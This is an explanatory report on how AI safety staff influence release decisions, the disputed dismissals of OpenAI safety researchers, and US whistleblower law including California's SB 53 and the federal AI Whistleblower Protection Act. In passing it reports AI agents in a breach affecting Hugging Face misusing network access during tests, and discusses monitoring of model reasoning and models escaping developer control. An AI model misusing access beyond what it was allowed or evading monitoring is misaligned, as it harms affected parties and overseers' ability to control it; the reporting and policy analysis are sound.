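Staff can influence a release without objecting to it. If a tester reports that GPT-6.1 Astra exceeds its authority and the executives agree that this is unacceptable, they stop the launch without her having to argue for it. A tester whose bosses disagree with her is in a harder position, and none of the 2026 pauses is known to have begun with such a disagreement.

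The breach led OpenAI to give some employees more power over tests. When OpenAI's monitors send an alert of the highest severity, the people on call should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Under that rule, responders to the 27 June alert would probably have had to stop the run, because the agents were misusing the network. The rule covers training and testing but does not let anyone stop a launch.

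### Would longer tests have changed anything?

Extra time changes a release decision only if testers find something new that is serious enough for executives to act on. The GPT-4o complaints don't show that more time would have led to such a finding. A second week might have turned up nothing, as the testers seem to have expected, or it might have given the Safety Advisory Group time to notice a weakness that everyone else had missed.

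Leaks are a biased sample, because an employee who thinks the tests were rushed has a reason to call a journalist and one who had plenty of time does not. The known cases can show that testing is sometimes rushed, but not how often. The companies' reassurances are biased the other way, because the companies want customers and regulators to trust their products.

Internal records could settle much of this question. The most useful would be a test plan dated before the company chose its launch date. If the plan for GPT-4o had allowed four weeks and the team got one, investigators could see which tests were dropped and who agreed to it. If the plan had always allowed one week, the complaint would be that the company planned too little time, not that it cut testing short.

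Investigators would also need the dated test results, including a list of unfinished tests and the model version used in each test. The version information would show whether OpenAI's tests of "near final" models in 2025 applied to the models it released. The sign-offs should record when each person received the results and whether anyone objected. An approval dated an hour after the results arrived would suggest that nobody had examined them closely.

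For the Hugging Face breach, the important records are the on-call discussion of 27 June, the approval to restart the tests on 7 July, and whatever the internal team wrote down in late May. These would show whether anyone wanted to stop and, if so, what managers told them. The Alabama investigation might obtain some of these documents, but they may not become public.

A company could also test the effect of extra time by giving a new team several months to evaluate a model it had released after a short evaluation. The team would use the same version and wouldn't be told what the first team found. The short evaluation failed if the new team discovers a dangerous ability that should have triggered stronger safeguards, but if they find nothing new, the hurry probably did no harm in that case. The experiment would not show how executives would have responded to a worrying result a few days before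 the launch. To learn that, someone would have to compare executives' decisions across many releases, including those that never led to a complaint.

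## Were staff dismissed for objecting, and could they prove it?

Since 2024, OpenAI has dismissed staff in three disputes after they objected to its plans or warned about safety or security. Each time the company gave a different reason, which the dismissed staff rejected. No court has ruled on any of these cases, and OpenAI has published little of its evidence. But under some laws, an employee only has to show that her objection played a part in her dismissal. Her employer then has to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

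### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people. In April 2024 the company fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK noted at the time that it was unclear what OpenAI thought they had leaked.

Aschenbrenner gave his account on a podcast two months later, and thezvi summarised it in *OpenAI #8*. He said he had written a memo criticising OpenAI's security and shared it with board members, and that human resources had given him a warning. When OpenAI fired him, he said, it told him the memo was a major reason.

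He also admitted sharing a document with three outside researchers but called it harmless brainstorming, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In July 2024 an OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal and that the company disagreed with his description of its security.

Both sides therefore accept that Aschenbrenner raised security concerns. They disagree about whether the document contained secrets and whether he was fired because of the memo. Office politics may also have contributed to his dismissal. The Decoder described him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had joined a failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Aschenbrenner had also refused to sign a staff letter demanding that the board resign over that attempt.

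Other employees had also been warning OpenAI's leaders about security since before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, according to five people familiar with the matter cited in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. This makes it more likely that his memo was sincere, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI fired him. If colleagues made the same complaints to the board and kept their jobs, that would help the company's case.

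### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed "adult mode", a planned feature that would let ChatGPT write erotica. The company accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called this "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

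Sayidali, Ganz and Koch write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that OpenAI fired an employee within weeks of her objection, and that she had also raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised.

Of the three disputes, this one is the most directly about a release decision. The public also knows the least about it, because OpenAI has not published the discrimination complaint or the findings of any investigation. The company may have good reasons, since the male colleague is entitled to some privacy and an employer has to take such a complaint seriously whoever it concerns.

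The timing is suspicious but far from conclusive. A senior safety executive probably objects to many launches, so almost any dismissal would come soon after an objection. Both sides may also be partly right, since managers who were tired of her objections might have treated a real complaint against her more harshly than the same complaint against someone else.

### Korbak, Balesni and Wang

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI until around 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the breach of Hugging Face, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that examined the breach. Wang, a programme manager, had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement in July.

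They criticised the company openly. Thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a post in which Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that it allowed him to say so.

Korbak and Balesni were especially worried about losing the ability to check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, they led a paper urging companies to preserve this ability. Some newer models do more of their reasoning internally, which can make them more capable but harder to supervise.

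A Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the fullest account of what happened next. That summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for AI companies to avoid the more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel and later wrote a similar proposal himself. He says he discussed his version with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent it to Greenblatt only after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it and he had removed company secrets.

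METR then hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help examine the records of the breach. Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak also argued at OpenAI that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president for research and safety, wanted to keep METR from seeing the company's intellectual property.

On 1 September the technology site The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak.

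OpenAI's security investigators called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the chats with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their messages to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 pm, and fired them.

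The table sets out the reasons they say OpenAI gave them, using their statements to the Journal and on X.

| Person | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply | OpenAI's public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, and contact with an outsider through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had said wrong | It had not approved Signal, but his use of it was not the only reason |
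| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission, and never shared company secrets | The same comment about Signal |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had the access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, and opened one sensitive email by mistake | It had no problem with the access itself |

In a post quoted by Financial Express, Wang wrote that her phone's mail app mixed the executive's messages with her own, and that she immediately told the executive about the mistake. OpenAI's comment suggests that the company objected to something she did with the access, but it has not said what.

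Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and all three researchers deny sharing any with outsiders. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. That may be true, but an investigator looking for a leak would want to know what the messages contained.

OpenAI also had reason to worry about its secrets. On 13 October, federal agents arrested one of its engineers and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to NDTV. The case has no known connection to the three researchers.

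### The letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They denied being The Information's source and wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with directors and executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models and let its safety researchers talk openly with outside colleagues. They also wanted clear rules for these contacts, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Their recommendations did not include a request for their jobs back.

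According to the letter, the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented, and staff worked out internal policies as they went along. This helps the researchers' case, because it is unfair to dismiss someone for breaking a rule that did not exist at the time. But they could still have broken the company's ordinary confidentiality rules, which continued to apply.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, that it agreed with the researchers about outside auditors and monitoring, and that it would not discuss individual employment matters further.

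OpenAI also told Forlini (2026), for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct. An NPR report, KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, adds that OpenAI accused the three of repeatedly breaking its policies, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator.

These statements are vague, but they don't clearly contradict one another. In its first statement, a week before the letter, OpenAI had already accused the three of breaking rules on "accessing" as well as handling sensitive information, which fits the later claim about Wang's use of the inbox.

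Privacy is a reasonable explanation for OpenAI's public silence, but a much weaker one for its not telling the researchers in writing what they had done. The three say they never received a written explanation, and Balesni publicly invited the company to send him one.

Korbak thinks OpenAI fired him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think, according to The Indian Express (2026). Balesni at first wrote on X that the company had fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*. He later wrote that part of him hoped it was only "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

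His later suggestion deserves more attention than it has had. OpenAI had tolerated the three researchers' criticism for months, and the new event in September was the leak. Investigators who badly wanted to find its source could have mistaken normal contact with Greenblatt for misconduct. That would be unjust to the researchers, but not retaliation. But managers who already resented the researchers may have been quicker to believe they had done something wrong.

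The dismissals can discourage other staff whatever OpenAI's motive was. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. His account is second-hand, and he has an obvious interest in the dispute. But employees who can't find out which contact with METR led to Korbak's dismissal can't know which contacts are safe for them.

### Congress, METR and the rules for staff

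Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said on the day the news broke, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers," according to Common Dreams. On 29 October, he and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman asking him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

They put 11 sets of questions to OpenAI and asked for answers by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. Unlike a committee subpoena, a letter of this kind doesn't oblige the company to answer.

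The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report about two other warnings. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees had told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If the report is accurate, it is the most direct evidence so far that the rush to release models contributed to the breach. OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar in August.

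The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. But on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators, even though METR had hired Greenblatt by then. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

All three researchers still objected to the terms. In September, Altman had promised evaluators the same access as employees, but the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal chat system, and their assignments are narrow. Balesni wrote that in his last week at the company he saw auditors bargaining for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

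The new agreements make it clearer to some staff whom they may talk to. Apollo Research, one of the four evaluators, can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

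This rule is clearer than the one Korbak worked under, but it is bad for an employee with a complaint. If she isn't on the approved list and contacts the evaluator, her employer will learn of it before she can explain the problem.

Anthropic chose a different rule in October, which its employees can read before they talk to METR. The company gave METR "employee-like access" and told staff to share information with the evaluator, except in categories such as model architectures, the internal designs of its models. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic thought these designs were too likely to leak. OpenAI had a similar concern, since it suspected its researchers of leaking the same kind of information.

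### Dismissals at Google

Google had similar disputes before ChatGPT existed. Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, left in December 2020 after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or take Google employees' names off it. She set conditions for staying, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. She says it fired her.

Two months later Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, who had been searching her work emails for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google accused Mitchell of breaking its security policies by moving confidential documents outside the company. In 2022 it also cited data security when it fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had publicly claimed that its LaMDA chatbot was sentient.

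None of these Google disputes was about whether to release a model, but the company's explanations resemble those OpenAI gave for dismissing Aschenbrenner and the three researchers. Confidentiality rules are a convenient ground for dismissal because they are broad and most people who consult outsiders come close to breaking one. But an employee who thinks managers are ignoring her also has more reason to take documents or call someone outside.

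OpenAI's disputes are unusually well documented because both sides have spoken in public. This doesn't show that OpenAI retaliates more often than its competitors, since a company whose staff are too frightened to complain, or which settles every dispute confidentially, might have no public cases.

### How a court would decide

An employee who sues for retaliation must first show that she made a protected disclosure. An objection to adult mode might not count as one, even if it was sincere. She must then connect the disclosure to her dismissal. Managers seldom put a retaliatory motive in writing, so courts often look at the timing, whether the company followed its usual procedure, and how it treated other employees who did the same thing.

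American laws differ in how strong the connection between the report and the dismissal has to be. Under the "but-for" standard, the employee must prove that she would have kept her job if she had not made the report. In *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), the Supreme Court applied this standard to retaliation claims under the main federal law on employment discrimination. The report need not be the only cause, but she loses if the company would have fired her without it, even if her boss was also angry about it.

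The "contributing factor" standard is easier for the employee to meet, because she has to show that her report played at least some part in the decision. The employer can still win, but only by proving with "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have made the same decision without the report. That is a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases, where a claim just has to be more likely true than not.

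The Supreme Court explained the contributing-factor standard in *Murray v. UBS* (2024). Trevor Murray wrote research for investors at the bank UBS, and federal rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant his reports. UBS fired him soon afterwards and said it was cutting costs.

Murray sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron. A jury found in his favour, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not told jurors that Murray had to prove UBS intended to retaliate. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled that he had to prove only that his report contributed to the decision to fire him, not that his bosses felt any hostility towards him.

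In 2025 the same appeals court threw out the verdict again, because the trial judge had told jurors that a report could count if it "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire the employee. The majority held that the report must actually have contributed to the decision. An employee therefore can't win just by showing that her complaint was the kind that might lead a manager to fire her.

California's SB 53, whose protections for AI company staff took effect in January 2026, also uses the contributing-factor standard. The employee must show that her protected activity more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. California's general whistleblower law already divided the burden of proof this way, so Aschenbrenner could have relied on the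 same standard in 2024 if that law covered his memo.

### One dismissal under two standards

Under both standards, the jury must decide whether the company would have fired her anyway. The standards differ in which side has the burden of proof and how certain the jury must be.

In a hypothetical case, a tester makes a protected disclosure to California's attorney general in March about a dangerous model. In April, the company finds during a routine security check that she has emailed confidential test logs to her personal account, and fires her.

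She sues and obtains the company's records. They show that it has caught ten other employees doing the same thing with similar files, none of whom had made a report. It dismissed six and warned the other four. She also finds a note from the meeting where managers decided to fire her, in which one manager wrote that the emails were serious and that her complaint "didn't help her".

Under the contributing-factor standard, the note is good evidence that the complaint contributed to her firing. The company then has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. Courts don't attach a number to that standard, but suppose a jury has to be about 75% sure. The company's record supports only 60% confidence, so she wins.

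Under the but-for standard, she has to show that she would probably have kept her job if she had not complained. The same record suggests that she had only a 40% chance of keeping it, so she loses, even though a manager wrote down that her complaint had hurt her.

Real juries don't calculate like this, and one might give the manager's note much more weight. But the example shows that the choice of standard matters in the cases between the extremes. The company would probably win under either standard if it had dismissed all ten of the other employees, and the tester would probably win under either if it had dismissed only two.

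### Applying the test to OpenAI

If a court believed Aschenbrenner's account that OpenAI cited the memo as a reason for dismissing him, he would have a strong argument about causation. He would find it harder to show that a memo about poor security was a protected disclosure.

The executive's case would depend mostly on the discrimination complaint. OpenAI's stated reason has nothing to do with adult mode, so if the complaint was well founded and the company usually dismisses people for such conduct, OpenAI could win even under SB 53. Sayidali and colleagues write that "almost no one can prove" her dismissal was retaliation. That is a fair description of outsiders who have only public information, but a court could order OpenAI to hand over its files, and under the contributing-factor standard she would not have to prove everything herself.

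By Korbak's account, OpenAI admitted that it fired him over his communication with METR. But SB 53 protects reports to government authorities and to certain people inside the company, and METR is neither. He would have a stronger claim based on the concerns about monitoring that he raised with his own managers, though he would need evidence that those concerns contributed to the decision to fire him.

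Wang would have to show that she was not dismissed simply because of the email incident. If OpenAI usually warns staff who open the wrong message and report it, her dismissal would look suspicious. If she opened the executive's messages repeatedly and on purpose, the company would have a strong defence, even if some managers also disliked her campaign to slow AI development.

None of the three is known to have sued.

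### The records that matter

Some of these questions have simple factual answers. OpenAI's mail logs should record how often Wang opened the executive's messages, and her requests to the IT department should be dated. Balesni's account depends on whether someone at OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and what that person allowed him to share. If he has the permission in writing, OpenAI would need to show that he went beyond it.

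Knowing how OpenAI treated the other employees whom investigators questioned in September would be even more useful. If several of them had also used disappearing messages with outsiders, had never criticised the company's safety work, and kept their jobs, that would be strong evidence for the researchers. If OpenAI fired or disciplined everyone who had used disappearing messages this way, its explanation would be much more believable.

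How investigators first chose suspects in the leak also matters. It would support OpenAI's account if they started with the people who had access to Astra's design, but not if they started with those who had complained about it. Still, an investigator might reasonably suspect a critic of leaking the information.

In the executive's case, it matters whether the discrimination complaint came before or after her objection. If it came before, it would be hard to dismiss as an excuse for firing her. If it came after, a court would want to know who encouraged it and whether the people who judged it were also trying to launch adult mode. The document Aschenbrenner shared would show whether he disclosed secrets, and any written warning from human resources would show whether OpenAI had already punished him for going to the board.

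The deleted Signal messages may be gone for good. Under the but-for standard, this would mainly hurt the researchers, who would have to prove their case without them. Under SB 53 it could hurt OpenAI more, because once the researchers showed that their objections played a part, the company would have to prove its own account of the dismissals by clear and convincing evidence. But a jury might wonder why the researchers had set the messages to disappear.

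## Which warnings does the law protect?

Whether the law protects a warning about an AI model depends heavily on where the employee works and what she reports. Many American laws still protect only reports of a suspected violation, and a rushed safety test may not be one.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a large frontier developer in San Francisco is testing whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The test plan allows three weeks, but her manager tells her to finish in one because of the launch date. She reports this, and the company fires her for it. The model hasn't been released to the public, and nobody has been harmed. She knows that one week is too short to find out whether the model is dangerous, but she has no proof that it is.

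### Reporting a broken law

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, and Congress has protected private-sector workers one industry at a time. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* gives nuclear energy and airlines as examples. Congress has not passed a whistleblower law for the AI industry.

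State law fills part of the gap. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees in every industry who have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken the law. They may report the suspected violation to a government agency, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the AI law research group LawAI, explains that the statute leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test their models, and doesn't protect a report of danger unless the danger also involves a violation of the law.

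Before 2026, this statute probably would not have protected the engineer, because no California law required her company to carry out its own test plan.

New York's rule is broader. Section 740 of its Labor Law also protects people who reasonably believe that an employer's practice poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the practice is legal. According to LawAI, a risk of significant harm to one person can be enough. The section covers former employees and many independent contractors. An employee can report to a supervisor or a public body, but before going to a public body she must normally try to tell her employer, with exceptions such as when she reasonably fears an imminent and serious danger. If she wins in court, she can get her job back (or pay in place of it), lost wages and legal costs, and punitive damages if the retaliation was wilful.

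Illinois now has a rule similar to New York's, which Sayidali and colleagues treat as the exception among the states. Since January 2025, Illinois's general Whistleblower Act has protected employees who believe in good faith that an employer's practice poses a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public.

Which of these state laws applies generally depends on where the employee works. A colleague doing the same job in the company's New York office could therefore have protection that the engineer in San Francisco lacked.

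### Securities law and OpenAI's contracts

According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may also protect staff at companies listed on a stock exchange who report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. The engineer could use this law if her company was listed and had told investors that every model went through a three-week biological test. If it had made no such claim, the safety problem she reported would have no clear link to investors.

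A separate SEC rule, 21F-17, forbids anyone from obstructing a person who wants to tell the agency about a possible securities violation. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement can break this rule. The rule also applies to private companies.

In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's staff contracts broke the rule. According to their letter, which the Washington Post made public, staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also alleged that staff had to give up any reward for reporting to the SEC, and that the ban on criticising OpenAI made no exception for such reports.

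OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. This only partly answers the complaint, because an employee who has signed a contract forbidding her to speak may not trust a policy that allows it. The complaint had a precedent in 2023, when the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over exit agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower rewards.

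A complete victory for the whistleblowers would still have done little to help someone in the engineer's position, because the rule covers only reports about securities violations. But the whistleblowers also sent their letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, who introduced a whistleblower bill for the AI industry the following year.

### What SB 53 added in California

California acted before Congress by passing SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025), which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company that ignores its framework can now be breaking state law, which closes the gap that Bommasani and colleagues described before the act passed. Any employee who reports such a breach can rely on California's general whistleblower statute.

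The engineer's protection may therefore depend on how her employer worded its framework. She can report a violation if the company promised three weeks of biological testing, but if it promised only "appropriate" testing, her manager can argue that one week was enough. This gives companies a reason to write vaguely. They can also change a framework, as long as they publish any material change and a justification for it within 30 days.

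She might get a second chance to report after the launch, though the public would already have the model. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new frontier model, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it followed its framework. If the summary implied that the full test had taken place, she could report that as a violation.

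SB 53 also protects some reports of danger when nobody has broken the law, but only if they come from a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries after a company loses control of a model, and some thefts of a model's weights.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines through three conditions:

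- A single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.
- The model would materially contribute to that harm.
- The model would do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

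The engineer is almost certainly a covered employee, and a biological weapon could easily kill more than 50 people. It would be harder for her to show a "danger". She has good reason to believe that the test is too short, but the company can say that she has no reason to believe the model is dangerous. She might reply that its predecessor came close to a danger threshold and that the new model is more capable. A court could accept that as reasonable cause, but she would have to risk her job before finding out whether it would.

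Other serious dangers fall outside the definition. If a criminal gang directed a model to attack hospitals, the attack would not qualify, however many people died, because it would have human oversight. LawAI also points out that a model might contribute to hundreds of deaths at different times and in different ways without any "single incident" reaching the threshold.

A covered employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. These recipients do not include journalists or outside evaluators.

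Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must update the employee every month and share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any officer or director the employee accuses of wrongdoing. This improves on OpenAI's written policy, under which a safety concern reaches the board only if someone passes it on. But a company could finish a one-week test and release the model long before the next quarterly report.

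An employee may use this channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. An honest employee with weak evidence could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under the act if the company identified her and punished her.

SB 53's most useful remedy may be a temporary order, because an employee can get one quickly. A judge can grant one, for example to put the employee back at work, if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated. The judge must consider whether the punishment will frighten the employee's colleagues, and the order stays in force during an appeal. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees, and she can seek damages under California's other employment laws.

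The fine for retaliation is small. The state's labor commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, while the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a breach of the safety framework. A large developer under the act has at least $500 million in annual revenue, of which $10,000 is 0.002%. A lawsuit by the employee is probably a greater deterrent than the fine.

### Criticism of the California law

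Critics of SB 53 mostly object to how few people it covers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition of a covered employee "quite narrow" and says the act sets no proper time limit for bringing a claim.

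Every employee of a large developer can now report a breach of its safety framework, so "illusion" is too strong a word. But the criticism is fair for people who see a danger that breaks no rule. Contractors have no protection under SB 53, even if they carry out the tests, and employees may not know whether they are covered. The definition might include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, think the state could fix much of this by how it interprets the law.

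The act also applies to very few companies, because a frontier developer must have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to qualify, and only OpenAI as a large developer. More companies have probably qualified since then, as they train with more computing power, but an engineer may not know whether her employer is one of them.

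New York's frontier law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has no whistleblower section, so staff will rely on section 740, which already covers more people than SB 53 and protects warnings about less severe dangers. It is unclear whether the frontier law that Illinois passed in 2026 adds any protection for staff, but the state's general whistleblower law covers many of the same warnings.

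### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 15 May 2025. It would apply nationwide and cover current and former employees and independent contractors in any job. It has no threshold for computing power or revenue.

The bill protects reports that a company has broken federal law while developing, deploying or using AI, and reports that a security lapse could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system. Most important for release decisions, it also protects reports that a company has failed "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

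For all three, the person needs only a reasonable belief. She may report to a regulator, the attorney general, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, her supervisor, or someone else at the company with the power to act. The bill doesn't protect disclosures to the press or to an outside evaluator such as METR.

LawAI considers the protection for reports of danger the bill's most important feature, because the whistleblower doesn't have to identify a broken law. This protection would help the engineer more than SB 53's danger rule, since she wouldn't have to predict 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. But she would still need to reasonably believe a danger exists. Her manager could say that the company had not failed to respond to any danger, because nobody had found one.

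A warning that the company had breached its published framework wouldn't necessarily be protected either, because such a breach would violate California law and the bill covers only violations of federal law. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) proposes adding state AI laws to the bill. The group, which supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, also wants to protect people who refuse an order they reasonably believe would break the law, or who lawfully help a colleague make a report.

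Under the bill, no arbitration clause or other agreement could waive these rights. Many American employees have agreed, often before any dispute exists, to bring disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and the outcomes usually get little publicity. A state could not easily offer the same protection, because the Federal Arbitration Act generally overrides state laws that single out arbitration agreements.

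An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, and she had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. The remedies would be reinstatement, double her lost pay with interest, compensation for other losses, and her legal costs.

The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a six-year period for filing a claim, but in the bill that limit applies to lawsuits. The earlier complaint to the Department of Labor would follow the procedure in an aviation law, which gives employees 90 days to file. Unless Congress clarifies this, an employee who waits a year could lose her claim at the first stage.

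### Three attempts to pass it

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act went to the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. Twenty-two groups urged the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The original bill already covered independent contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors.

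The defence bill then stalled for reasons unrelated to whistleblowers. On 14 July a Senate motion to begin debate failed, with 50 votes in favour and 46 against. Democrats opposed it because of military action involving Iran and the size of the budget, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Senate had still not begun debate in early November.

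In late September, Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500.

There was no sign by early December that Congress had passed the protections. Lawmakers were still arguing over what to include in the defence bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If the protections don't pass as part of that bill or separately before this Congress ends in early January, their supporters will have to reintroduce them in the next one, when Democrats will control both chambers. The protections have had sponsors from both parties from the start, so the change of control need not hurt their chances, but they would have to go through committee again.

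### The Great American AI Act

A broader proposal could change both the federal and state rules. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists whistleblower protection among the draft's requirements, alongside transparency, incident reports and independent verification.

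Descriptions of the whistleblower clauses point to two different legislative models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traces the clauses to earlier bipartisan bills, which suggests an approach like Grassley's. But the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft turns "leading state-level" rules into national standards. The same office's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists defined terms including "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "large frontier developer", all of which appear in SB 53.

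If Congress copied Grassley's standard, the engineer could report a substantial and specific danger without meeting California's casualty threshold. If it copied SB 53, staff in other states would gain some protection, but the gap in hers would remain.

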